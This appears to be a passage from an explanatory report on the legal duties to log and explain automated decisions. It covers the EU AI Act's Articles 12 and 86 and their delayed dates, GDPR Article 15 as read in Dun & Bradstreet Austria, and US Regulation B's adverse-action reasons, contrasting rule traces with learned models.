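European and American laws already require some of this information, but none of the duties described here covers all six audit questions. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system works. For most of these systems, the article doesn't specify which facts about an individual decision the log must contain.

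Article 12 is not yet binding in December 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

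- *2 December 2027* for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions about public benefits and credit.
- *2 August 2028* for AI in regulated products, which would probably include medical software such as EndoGov.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

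Once the rules apply, organisations will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, which is short for medical decisions. EndoGov's risk groups reflect the chance of a recurrence within five years, so a hospital that kept its logs for only six months could delete them long before anyone had reason to question a classification.

Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear whether this right already applies, because most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026 but the main rules for the systems Article 86 covers start in December 2027. A patient whose doctor used AI in a regulated medical product may not have this right, since it covers only Annex III systems. The Act's preamble also excludes systems that only execute rules written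 by people, so a program like Robodebt's would probably fall outside the Act.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a program counts as AI. When a fully automated decision has serious effects on a person, Article 15 entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

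The words "actually applied" are a reason to prefer a rule trace to a plausible explanation written afterwards. The court also suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. A rule engine can compute this exactly. An end-to-end model can also be run on altered data, but the result doesn't reveal a general principle that would hold for other applicants.

American credit law requires something narrower. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually used, but the lender need not explain why a factor counted against the applicant. Lenders must also keep, for 25 months, the information they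 used for a consumer application, but the duty to give reasons doesn't require a rule version or a way to replay the decision.

A rule such as "income below the minimum" directly provides the reason for refusing a loan. When the refusal comes from a learned model, the lender must estimate which factors mattered most, and an unreliable explanation tool could lead it to give applicants false reasons. A lender that uses a wrapper must therefore record whether the model or a rule caused the refusal. If the model would have approved the loan but a minimum-income rule blocked it, the lender should tell the applicant about her income, not the weakest factor in her credit score.
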